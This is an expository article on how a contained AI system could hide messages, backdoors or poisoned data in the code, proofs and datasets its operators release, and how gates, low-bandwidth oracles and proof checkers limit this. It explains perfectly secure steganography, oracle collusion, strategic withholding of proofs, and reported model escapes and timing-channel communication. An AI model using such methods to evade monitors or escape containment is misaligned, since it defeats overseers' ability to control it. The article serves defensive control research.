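# Hidden information in the code, proofs, rules and data released from a contained AI system

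## Why the output of a contained AI system needs checking

A contained AI system is permitted to affect the outside world only through the output its operators release. It has no internet connection, no email account and no control over machines beyond its own. It produces artifacts, which are finished products such as programs, mathematical proofs, sets of decision rules and datasets. Its operators built it to get these artifacts, so they have to release some of them. The gate is the people and trusted software that inspect, alter, release or refuse artifacts. The receiver is the person, computer or other AI model that hidden content in an artifact would affect.

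An artifact can do its job and still carry hidden information. Two programs may sort the same list equally well but differ in many details, all chosen by the AI system that wrote them. Reviewers therefore have to judge both whether the artifact does what they asked for and how much room it leaves for content they did not ask for. That room, called hidden capacity, is the largest number of bits the artifact could carry beyond what its task requires. Computer scientists were studying versions of this problem half a century ago, when the contained system was an ordinary program rather than an AI.

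### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The customer wants the result but does not want the program's owner to learn the data. Lampson asked how to constrain the service so that it can pass information only to the customer, and called this the confinement problem.

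He saw two ways a service could harm its customer. It may do its work badly, which leaves wrong results as evidence, or it may leak, which generally leaves no sign. The same difference applies to artifacts. Ordinary tests can expose a program that computes wrong answers, but a program that computes right answers and also carries a message passes them.

Lampson sorted leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the service can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is entitled to produce. Covert channels, in his strict sense, are things not intended for information transfer, such as the service's effect on the system's load. His example of a legitimate channel is the bill, which the service's owner has to see and which could encode the customer's secrets. Lampson judged that restricting the form of bills would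 shrink the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that bringing it to zero would take much more drastic measures.

An artifact is more like Lampson's bill than his system load, because the operators intend it to leave. Lampson treated whatever the service returned to its customer as safe. The operators of a contained AI system are in the customer's position, but they must be suspicious of what the system returns to them.

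Lampson's remedies still apply. He dismissed total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, as "quite impractical", since even innocuous-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. A milder rule lets the program call other programs if each is either trusted or also confined. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. For example, the customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or reject the job. Enforcing masking on covert channels may have serious drawbacks, such as slowing the program down, so Lampson also mentioned limiting how much the channels can carry, for customers who can tolerate some leakage. Today's gates can similarly remove choices from the AI system or count the choices that remain.

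### The prisoners' problem

Ten years after Lampson described a customer's worry about a program, Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described the same worry about letters. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every message and will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees one in cipher. He lets the letters through because he hopes to slip in a forgery. The prisoners expect this, so they insist on being able to authenticate what they receive. They have to plan the escape in messages that look harmless to the warden.

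The prison was a stand-in for arms control. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The messages would have needed digital signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that signatures of this kind could also carry hidden information, which a monitor could miss even after reading the whole message and confirming the signature.

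That discovery gave the field the term "subliminal channel", meaning a hidden path inside a cryptographic part of a message, such as a signature, that the message needs for legitimate reasons. "Covert channel" can now mean any path that carries information although it was not meant to, which is broader than Lampson's definition. Steganography is the activity of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that nobody notices it, and cryptographers have since given "nobody notices" formal definitions. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, warns in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* against confusing it with cryptography, which hides what a message means but not that it exists. The existence of a message can itself be incriminating, as when a soldier exchanges enciphered messages with a hostile government.

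Anderson also distinguishes passive wardens, who watch and raise the alarm, from active wardens, who change what passes through their hands to try to destroy anything hidden in it. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens who deleted lovers' X's, shifted the hands of watches, replaced loose stamps and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. The rewording had kept the ordinary meaning but disturbed something else. An active gate tries to do the same to a program or a dataset.

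A contained AI system may be able to hide messages for someone outside without having agreed on a code with them. Anderson showed that the two parties need no shared secret in advance if the sender knows the receiver's public key (a published number with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read). By his account, the scheme fails if the warden checking the messages also alters them. The lack of earlier contact is therefore weak protection when the checker only reads the output, though somewhat better when the checker also rewrites it.

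### What hidden content can do

Both classic problems concern a message that somebody reads. Artifacts from an AI system can also have hidden effects in two other ways, each with a different receiver.

An artifact can carry information to a person or another AI system. Suppose a contained system writes a proof, and an AI assistant outside containment reads the proof to summarise it. The proof's wording could also contain a hidden message to the assistant, even if the theorem is true and the proof is valid.

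An artifact can also carry out hidden actions when somebody runs it. A payroll program might pay every employee correctly but also copy the staff records to another machine under a condition its author chose. Hidden behaviour triggered by such a condition is called a backdoor. The receiver is the computer that runs the program, so nobody has to read or decode anything and no accomplice is needed.

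Finally, an artifact can change a model that learns from it. For example, a company might train a customer-service model on thousands of sample conversations from a contained system, and the trained model, which is the receiver here, might then nudge customers towards one supplier. This is called data poisoning if particular examples in the set cause the effect. Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data with no visible connection to them.

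The same file can have several receivers. People may run a published program, an AI system may read it, and a developer may later collect it as training data. A gate that checks for only the first use is incomplete, but how many later uses it should cover is a matter of judgement, and Lampson and Simmons give no guidance on this.

### Counting in bits

Information theory measures hidden information in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, since each answer halves the number of options left. For N equally likely options, the number of bits is log2 N, the power of 2 that equals N, so 1,024 options take 10 bits. Identifying one silo in Simmons's field of 1,000 takes just under 10 bits, so a very small leak in the signatures would have been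 enough to reveal a location.

Options are often not equally likely, and entropy extends the count to that case. If an output Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log2 p(y),

where the sum runs over all possible values. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is, on average, before seeing the output. A verdict that comes out "accept" or "reject" with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If it comes out "accept" nine times in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because the observer could mostly have guessed. With N possible values entropy can never exceed log2 N, and it reaches that figure only when all the values are equally likely.

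Mutual information connects the output with a secret. Let S be something that the AI system knows and the receiver does not. Write H(S|Y) for the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, once the receiver has seen Y. Then

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y)

is the amount that the receiver has learned. It is zero if the output has no connection with the secret, and it equals H(S) if the output gives the secret away completely. The quantity is symmetric, so it also equals H(Y) − H(Y|S), and since H(Y|S) cannot be negative,

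I(S;Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log2 N.

If the gate lets through only one of N possible outputs, the receiver learns at most log2 N bits from the choice, whatever the secret is, whatever code the sender and receiver share, and however clever the sender is. This limit explains the appeal of the low-bandwidth oracle, an AI system that may only pick its answer from a short list. The limit holds only if N counts every outcome the receiver can tell apart, including no answer arriving.

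The bound limits only the average, so a single output can reveal more. Suppose a missile is in one of 1,024 silos, and a lamp lights only if the missile is in the first. The lamp has two states, so it can convey at most 1 bit on average, and here it conveys about 0.01 bits. But in the one case in 1,024 when the lamp lights, the observer learns all 10 bits of the missile's location.

The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information I(X;Y) between its input X and its output Y that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. Suppose a gate rewrites artifacts so that each hidden bit flips with probability 11 per cent. The capacity per hidden bit is then 1 minus the entropy of an 11-to-89 gamble, or about half a bit. If the gate flips each hidden bit with probability one half, the capacity is zero. A smaller probability only slows the sender, which can make up for the errors with a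 longer message. Lampson had already made the same point about system load. A program with any nonzero effect on the load can send information reliably, though perhaps very slowly. Anderson reaches a similar conclusion for steganography. A warden who can separate the hidden content from the visible content can close the channel by replacing the hidden part with noise, but otherwise he can often only reduce the rate.

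For a large artifact, log2 N taken over all possible files is far too loose an upper bound. A program of 10,000 bytes is one of 2^80,000 possible files of that length, which gives a ceiling of 80,000 bits. Most of that content has to be as it is for the program to work, and only the remainder can carry hidden information. According to Anderson, the covert capacity is at most the entropy of the permitted encodings minus the entropy of the permitted underlying content. He leaves open whether anyone can tighten this bound or find a lower one. In practice, both entropies are hard to determine for real programs or proofs.

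The number of bits an AI system releases caps what a reader can learn from its output, but it may do little to limit the harm when a computer runs that output as code. If the system offers one of two programs and one of them contains a backdoor, the choice between them is a single bit, but the damage depends on what the program does.

### Containment in 2026

Until recently most of this was of interest mainly to designers of secure operating systems. Then AI companies began to cut their own models off from the network. OpenAI set out its rules on 18 November 2026 in a document on how it handles its most advanced ("frontier") models, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document treats research, use by staff and public release as separate stages with separate safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. In the research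 stage OpenAI relies chiefly on isolation and monitoring, on the ground that alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, cannot yet prevent harm by itself. Training runs without a connection to the internet, inside three layers:

- a sandbox that limits what the model may do
- a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer beneath it
- a network and cloud boundary that shuts the whole cluster off from the internet

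OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models generate in this stage. If a model is detected reaching the internet, the monitoring system calls in the security team and automatically halts the job. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In July 2026 one of OpenAI's research models escaped its isolation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to *Rogue AI threat* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, OpenAI now wants the boundary around its models to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the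 models use a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. Kitson adds that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

OpenAI's research stage is almost a pure case of a contained AI system, but the later stages are not. 日本時事新聞 reports that once staff start using a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, and OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment tests, automatic filters and monitoring.

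Isolation does not control the files that people deliberately take out. OpenAI gives the size of research projects as one reason for strict control in research, citing a team of 10,000 AI agents that it assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A solution is of little use while it stays inside the cluster. Another reason is that training involves a huge number of actions that no person reviews individually, so nobody can assume that a human has already followed how the system produced an artifact.

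In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Anyone making a comparable argument for releasing an artifact would have to name its likely receivers and state how much information it could carry to each.

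Information can leave a machine through channels other than finished files. Shmatikov's lecture slides on Lampson's note, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, distinguish declared outputs from timing channels, which transmit information by when something happens rather than by what it is. Kitson reports that in OpenAI's own tests, some models used hardware timing to communicate between isolated machines. Defending against these physical side channels involves hardware and operating systems, a separate subject from the content of artifacts. A gate that inspects finished files can neither detect nor close them.

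## Limiting the output to a few bits

The strictest gate lets out only a choice from a list that the operators wrote in advance. The contained AI system picks an item, trusted software passes on its number, and the length of the list limits how much the receiver can learn. Most published work on this option concerns oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered allowing only the answers yes, no and undetermined. Each answer would carry less than 1.6 bits, so an oracle would need much longer to persuade its operators to do anything.

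An oracle can pass on more of a secret message if it is asked more questions or has more permitted answers to choose from. If it may state a probability to three significant figures, it has at least 900 possible answers, or nearly 10 bits per answer, though its operators may then need fewer follow-up questions. Even a one-word "yes" can push people towards a bad decision if they trust it.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

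Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worked the idea out in detail in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They modelled the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises its reward and gets the highest possible reward for escaping. At least one possible output, called e, would eventually lead people to release the oracle. An oracle with unrestricted output therefore picks e.

Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list L of allowed answers that leaves out e and anything like it. For questions that need freer answers, they suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allowing only messages shorter than K. In both cases safety depends on human judgement, because somebody has to consider what would follow from each answer on the list or guess K.

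Software then has to enforce the list, and Moon and Varshney show how to prove that it does in *Containment Verification* (2026). They treat the AI as a source of arbitrary choices from a fixed set of action types. Dafny, a program-verification tool, then checks that the surrounding software obeys its policy whatever the AI chooses, so the proof does not depend on the AI's abilities or aims. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for running AI agents, using an interface with four kinds of action. The guarantee is strong when the list of actions is narrow, but nearly worthless if it includes something as general as a command line. It does not cover deceptive content in a permitted answer, or timing and other side channels.

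The oracle's reward also has to end with the question. Suppose L is a list of companies, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the company that the oracle names, |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 11 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the third best earns 0.8 and naming the worst earns 0. The operators then pay the reward and close the episode. If the oracle could also earn rewards from later episodes, it might give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but together lead to its release. Another design enforces the limit physically by sealing the operator in a room with the computer. Opening the door ends the episode, so by the time the system can affect the outside world it has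 no more reward to gain.

The oracle's answer can come true because the operators read it and act on it. If investors buy whichever share the oracle names, for example, that share goes up. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this effect performativity and lists it among the fundamental problems with oracle predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

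Some useful questions, such as which research project to fund, have no obvious right answer even afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. In a 2019 forum post, *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for more questions of this kind and gave the example of choosing among a million AI safety projects. A choice among a million options carries about 20 bits, so even a "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose from a fairly long list. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the joint winners in the low-bandwidth category proposed predicting crime and criticising plans. To criticise a plan, the operators list possible lines of criticism and the oracle picks one. The operators then spend time on that line and on another chosen at random,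 and judge which was more useful.

### When safe answers combine

Two answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which is enough to pick one answer from a list of 32. Their question has 1,024 possible answers, or 10 bits, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the other 5.

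If the operators can check the first half of the answer by itself, they can run the first oracle, reward it, shut it down and then start the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem with this. But if nobody can check the first half without the second, neither oracle has been rewarded when the second one answers. Each could then supply half of a dangerous message, because an escape would bring both of them more reward than a correct answer would. Vetting each of the 32 items on L does not establish that all 1,024 pairs in L × L are safe.

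Checking each half separately removes the motive to collude, but the operators still read 10 bits, twice what they had judged safe. Unlike with a single 5-bit answer, they now rely on the rewards working as intended. A cap on total traffic would be a separate safeguard.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, relies on incentives entirely. The operators ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle answers with a number o. Usually they shut the oracle down without any reward and then read o. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" E happens instead, and nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

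R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there is not. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule. If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6 scores −4 and answering 4 scores −8 on average, so the oracle does best by giving the true average.

The oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from an answer that persuades people to release it. Its best strategy is to predict the average value F would have if nobody saw the answer.

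Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, the profit was 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when the network predicted 6. The network learned only from cases where the prediction was erased before anyone read it, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error did not fall to zero when people read the prediction, because the real profits were then 30 per cent above even a perfect counterfactual prediction. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its answers could have predicted 10.5 for the company that would have made 6, and that prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5.

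The experiment confirms that the reward favours the intended answer. It is not evidence about how a powerful system would behave, because the network it used has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and cannot plan an escape.

The design also needs an automatic scorer that resists manipulation, and somebody has to find out the true answer after an erasure. If the question was whether a medical treatment works, for example, the operators must test the treatment. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle's prediction would then take into account people's reactions to the second one's answer.

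For a gate, the main drawback of the counterfactual oracle is that its output has no size limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the operators can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores. The design therefore doesn't limit how much information the oracle could hide in its output, and it protects the operators only if the oracle really pursues the reward they set. One commenter on Armstrong's contest called a proposed use "incredibly dangerous" if the oracle had any ulterior motive.

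The contest also revealed a problem that does not require a disloyal oracle. One entrant suggested having a counterfactual oracle predict the message its operators would send to their past selves a week later if the oracle stayed silent, but noted that if a hostile AI had taken over by then, the oracle would predict that AI's message and deliver it a week early. A chain of oracles with overlapping time ranges could carry such a message back much further. Armstrong awarded $150 for this "bucket chain" flaw. A partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using oracles for N days whenever one that predicts N days ahead has an erasure. Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. One of them might advise against a plan that would stop a hostile AI if that AI would later give it the maximum reward.

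### Reporting only whether a proof is valid

A yes-or-no oracle can still lie, but a proof checker can prevent it from falsely answering "yes". The operators write down a theorem, and the contained AI system looks for a proof and gives it to a checker that is also inside containment. The checker reads the proof, discards it and outputs one bit indicating whether the proof was valid. *Boxed AI*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, calls such a system a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, after the set theory that most mathematicians use as their foundation.

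Nobody outside sees the proof, so its wording and structure cannot carry a message. If the theorem has no proof, the system cannot get a "valid" verdict unless the checker has a bug. Without such a bug, the system can influence the verdict only by failing on a theorem that it could have proved.

The same arrangement works for any problem whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying. The checker can confirm that a solution exists and then destroy the solution.

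Operators often want the solution itself, which is harder to release safely. If 1,024 circuit designs meet their requirements, the system's choice among them can carry 10 bits. One proposal is to accept only one solution, such as the shortest, with ties broken alphabetically. The checker then also has to confirm that no shorter solution exists, which may be much harder than checking the solution it has. In principle, it can do this with an interactive proof, in which it asks the system a series of questions that depend on random numbers it keeps secret. Interactive proofs work for problems well beyond NP, including every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It is unclear how much extra work they would require of the AI system in practice.

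In all these arrangements, operators who receive no valid proof cannot tell whether the theorem is false, the theorem is too hard for the system, or the system is withholding the proof. By withholding some answers, a system could steer its operators towards different questions and eventually towards a plan that suits it. If the operators submit 20 theorems that the system can prove, its choice of which ones to prove can carry up to 20 bits.

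The operators could stop using a system they suspect of withholding, or compare several systems on problems of known difficulty, but they often don't know in advance how hard a problem is. They could also plan the series of questions beforehand, including how each result affects the next question. That removes the system's influence over their reasoning, but they may not know enough at the start to plan a useful series.

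Timing is easier to deal with. If a reply can arrive in any of 1,024 seconds (about 17 minutes), its arrival time can carry 10 bits. The gate can prevent this by always waiting until a fixed deadline and treating a late reply as a failure.

### The safe number of bits

The number of bits a gate can safely let through is mostly guesswork. One informal estimate, posted on a web forum, put the threshold between 1 and 140,000 bits. The upper figure comes from role-play games in which one person plays a contained AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the AI in five such games. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that he persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of them, although the gatekeepers stood to win $10 by refusing. In one game of this kind that the AI player won, the conversation ran to about 14,000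 words. At around 10 bits per English word, that is 140,000 bits, or 17,500 bytes.

This shows that 140,000 bits can be too many, but not that 100,000 or even 1,000 would be safe. The count appears to include the gatekeeper's side of the conversation, and a more skilful persuader might need far fewer words. The gatekeepers also knew they were playing a game. The lower figure has even less support, because it rests on the reader's own feeling that a single yes or no would not make them release the AI.

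There may be no single safe limit on the number of bits, because the format also matters. One commenter argued that 14,000 words of free conversation might persuade someone, but 140,000 forecasts of "rain" or "no rain" would not. Another replied that the forecasts could spell out a message that somebody would eventually notice.

A short message can also matter a great deal, though its effect depends heavily on what the receiver already knows. The forum post states the core of special relativity in 65 characters, or 520 bits at 8 bits per character. Its author doubted that physicists in 1850 could have made much of it, partly because they did not yet share our sense of how important the speed of light is.

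### Harm from a single bit

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) takes this point to its limit, using Lampson's example of a service program that might hide a customer's secrets in its bill. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one part of the customer's file rather than another. But suppose the service and its owner can both reason strategically and know similar things about the world. Both might then recognise, without discussing it, that the most damaging fact in the file is whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, in which case the bill would need to carry only a yes or a no.

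A fact such as whether a particular customer will default can contain less than 1 bit of information, because most customers are unlikely to default. Cutting a channel from 1,000 bits to 1 bit therefore makes a large difference if the harm is spread across the whole file, but perhaps none if it depends on one such fact.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity does limit harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

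- The sender does not reason strategically.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact.

The argument is theoretical, and its second condition is the most open to doubt. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably made the same obvious choice in coordination games, but also preliminary work suggesting that success depends on shared materials and repeated contact. A contained AI system that has never dealt with its receiver may find it harder to coordinate. Operators can also try to keep damaging facts from the system. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that this is unlikely to help much, because a very intelligent system could infer a great deal just from the questions it is asked.

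Engineers already treat one bit as an acceptable risk in some settings. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that protects AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. FIDES ranks outputs by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. When an isolated model reads an untrusted email and reports only whether it contains a meeting request, the agent may act on the report because the email's influence is "limited to 1 bit".

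That reasoning is sound for prompt injection, where the attacker has to send a new instruction and one bit is too small to contain it. It does not answer Schroeder de Witt's objection, in which the receiver already knows what the bit means.

### Whether a narrow output is useful enough

According to Arbital's entry, the central difficulty of containment is finding a channel that cannot manipulate the operators but still carries information important enough to change the course of events. Yudkowsky, who wrote much of Arbital's material on AI, doubts that the theorem oracle's output would be important enough. The oracle might safely confirm that particular theorems have proofs, but, in the entry's words, "there is no known way to save the world" with that knowledge. Research often depends on finding the right theorem to state, but if the system may also suggest theorems, its output is no longer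 narrow.

A few bits of output can be valuable even if they aren't enough to save the world. In one example from the forum discussion, researchers give an AI system 10 vaccine formulations and ask for the best one, along with the best gap between doses, as a whole number of weeks from 1 to 12. The answer is one of 120 possibilities, or just under 7 bits. The researchers would run a clinical trial before giving the vaccine to everyone, so a bad answer would mainly waste time and money. Another suggestion was to have the system choose the 10 most promising of 200 research directions, which takes about 55 bits. Both examples work because people have already written down the options and can test the answer.

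The best measurements of how much narrow outputs reduce an AI system's usefulness come from work on prompt injection. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) split an AI agent in two. One part reads untrusted text but cannot act. It can send only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists to the other part, which acts without access to the text. In the shopping test, for example, the reading part reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, which together carry just under 7 bits. The researchers compared the split agents with ordinary ones on three tasks.

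| Task | Success, ordinary agent | Success, split agent | Attacks succeeding, ordinary agent | Attacks succeeding, split agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not measurably reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few scores or time slots contain all the relevant information. In bug fixing, it reduced successes by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of details that programmers describe in words when they report a bug. The attacks failed because the channel had no room for free text, but false information could still get through. A dishonest review could lead to a misleading score, and a misleading bug report could send the agent to the wrong file.

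The bug-fixing agent struggled even though its channel was wide compared with an oracle's. The reading part could choose from 52 bug categories and then list suspicious regions of code by file and line number. In a project with 1,024 files of 1,024 lines each, the file number and the first and last line numbers of a single region can carry up to 30 bits. The design keeps out instructions, but it leaves far more room for hidden information than a yes-or-no answer does.

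An output of a few bits is useful if the operators can list the possible answers in advance, for example when they ask which of their own designs to test or whether a theorem has a proof. It is too small to hold a new program, or a proof that they can read and learn from, because those consist of thousands of choices that the operators did not make.

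## Estimating how much an artifact could hide

When a contained AI system writes a whole program or proof, nobody has listed the possible outputs in advance, so the gate has to estimate how many there are. The limit of log2 N bits still applies, but N is now the number of artifacts the gate would accept for the task. Together, the artifacts it would refuse add only one more outcome, in which nothing arrives.

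N grows quickly with the number of independent choices. If a program has 30 places where its author could use either of two equally good forms, and no choice affects another, it has 2^30 possible versions, or about a billion, and the choice among them can carry 30 bits. Each additional choice of this kind doubles N and adds one bit, so hidden capacity tends to rise with length. A program of 10,000 lines with one such choice in every ten lines could carry 1,000 bits, enough for a sentence of 125 characters at 8 bits each.

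### Why N is hard to know

A reviewer who lists the free choices in a program finds only a minimum for N. Names, comments, layout and function order are easy to spot. The choice of algorithm, the last digits of a constant and the handling of a case that never comes up are easier to miss, and each adds capacity. An upper limit on N has to cover every artifact the gate would accept, including those nobody has thought of.

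Nobody can count the correct programs by comparing them, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. But N depends on what the gate accepts, which may differ from what is correct, and a stricter gate makes N smaller. If the gate only runs 500 tests, N includes every program that passes them, even those that behave incorrectly on other inputs.

Estimating how much ordinary prose could hide is even harder. Each word choice limits the next, so a reviewer can't simply multiply the options, and human reviewers don't apply a fixed rule about which texts they would accept. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) point out in *Provably Secure Steganography* that in many cases nobody has worked out how likely the various ordinary messages are, for example when they come from a person or from a video camera pointed at a complicated scene.

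Sampling helps only a little. If the operators ask the system for 1,000 versions of a program and all of them differ, they learn that N is at least 1,000, which corresponds to about 10 bits. The true figure could be 20 bits or 20,000. A system trying to hide information could also vary its output less while the operators are sampling it.

The gate can avoid much of this difficulty by making N small enough to count. For instance, it can accept only artifacts in canonical form, meaning that each set of artifacts treated as equivalent has one fixed way of being written.

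### What inspection can miss

Even without knowing N, a gate might hope to notice when an artifact contains a message. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined how well a hiding method avoids this. The definition compares two probability distributions, P_C for ordinary content and P_S for content with a message in it, using their relative entropy:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log2 [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

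where the sum runs over every possible piece of content x. Relative entropy is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive if they differ. A hiding method is ε-secure if the relative entropy is below ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

For example, suppose a report can use either of two wordings. Ordinary authors use each wording half the time, but an author who is hiding a message uses the first one 60 per cent of the time. The relative entropy is then about 0.03 bits. If half of all reports hide a message, a checker who sees one report does best by suspecting it only if it uses the first wording, and is right 55 per cent of the time. If the report contains 100 such independent choices, the relative entropy rises to about 3 bits, and the best checker is right about 84 per cent of the time. Small differences add up over a long artifact, so a careful sender has to imitate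 ordinary content very closely.

Cachin's checker has unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues consider a checker with limited time and measure its advantage:

|Pr(alarm, given a hidden message) − Pr(alarm, given ordinary content)|.

In the example with one choice of wording, the alarm goes off 60 per cent of the time for a hidden message and 50 per cent of the time otherwise, so the advantage is 10 percentage points. A method is secure in this sense if the advantage of every time-limited checker is negligible. "Negligible" means that as the secret key shared by sender and receiver gets longer, the advantage falls faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. The checker can look at any number of samples of ordinary content and can choose the messages for the sender to hide.

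Hopper and colleagues proved that methods of this kind exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do. The proof also requires ordinary content to be unpredictable enough that no possible next piece has a probability of one half or more. A second version of the result covers wardens who can make limited changes to messages. The practical weakness is that the sender must be able to draw perfect samples of ordinary content, which a human author, for example, may be unable to do.

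*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) returned to Cachin's stricter standard and proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it corresponds to a coupling between the encrypted message and ordinary content. A coupling links two random quantities without changing how either behaves by itself. If two fair coins were linked so that they always landed the same way up, a person who watched only one of them would still see a fair coin. Similarly, the gate sees the artifact but not the encrypted message linked to it. If the sender uses a perfectly secure method, neither a statistical test nor a human reader can do better than guess whether the artifact hides a message.

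These results assume that the sender and receiver already share a secret key, which a contained AI system may not have. The coupling result also assumes that the sender knows the exact distribution of ordinary content. A language model may meet that condition better than a human spy, because it computes the probabilities of its own ordinary output. Finding nothing suspicious at a gate therefore rules out clumsy hiding, but it is little evidence against hiding by a capable sender who prepared in advance.

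### The entropy of ordinary output as a limit

Perfect hiding still has a maximum size. Let M be the hidden message, S the artifact that carries it and C ordinary content. The receiver cannot learn more about M than the entropy of S, and under perfect security S has the same distribution as C. Therefore

I(M;S) ≤ H(S) = H(C).

The entropy of ordinary output caps the average amount of information that anyone can hide in it without changing its distribution. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that the methods that hide the most are those whose coupling has the lowest possible joint entropy.

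A sender can come close to this cap in some cases. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) deals with sources in which each item depends on only a limited number of earlier ones. The number of hidden bits per item can approach the entropy of such a source as the blocks get longer, so whoever runs a gate should not dismiss the cap as far too pessimistic. The capacity is smaller if the sender must start from a given original and may change it only slightly. In that case, according to *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2007), it is the largest achievable conditional entropy, which is how uncertain someone who knows the original remains about the altered version.

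The entropy can be well below log2 N. Suppose the gate would accept any of 1,024 programs, but an ordinary author writes one particular version half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other 1,023. The entropy is then about 6 bits, whereas log2 N is 10. A sender who wants to look ordinary over many releases can hide at most about 6 bits per program on average, but one who doesn't care about looking ordinary can hide 10. With a single release, there may be no pattern to notice. log2 N is therefore the safer figure for a gate that can't enforce the ordinary distribution.

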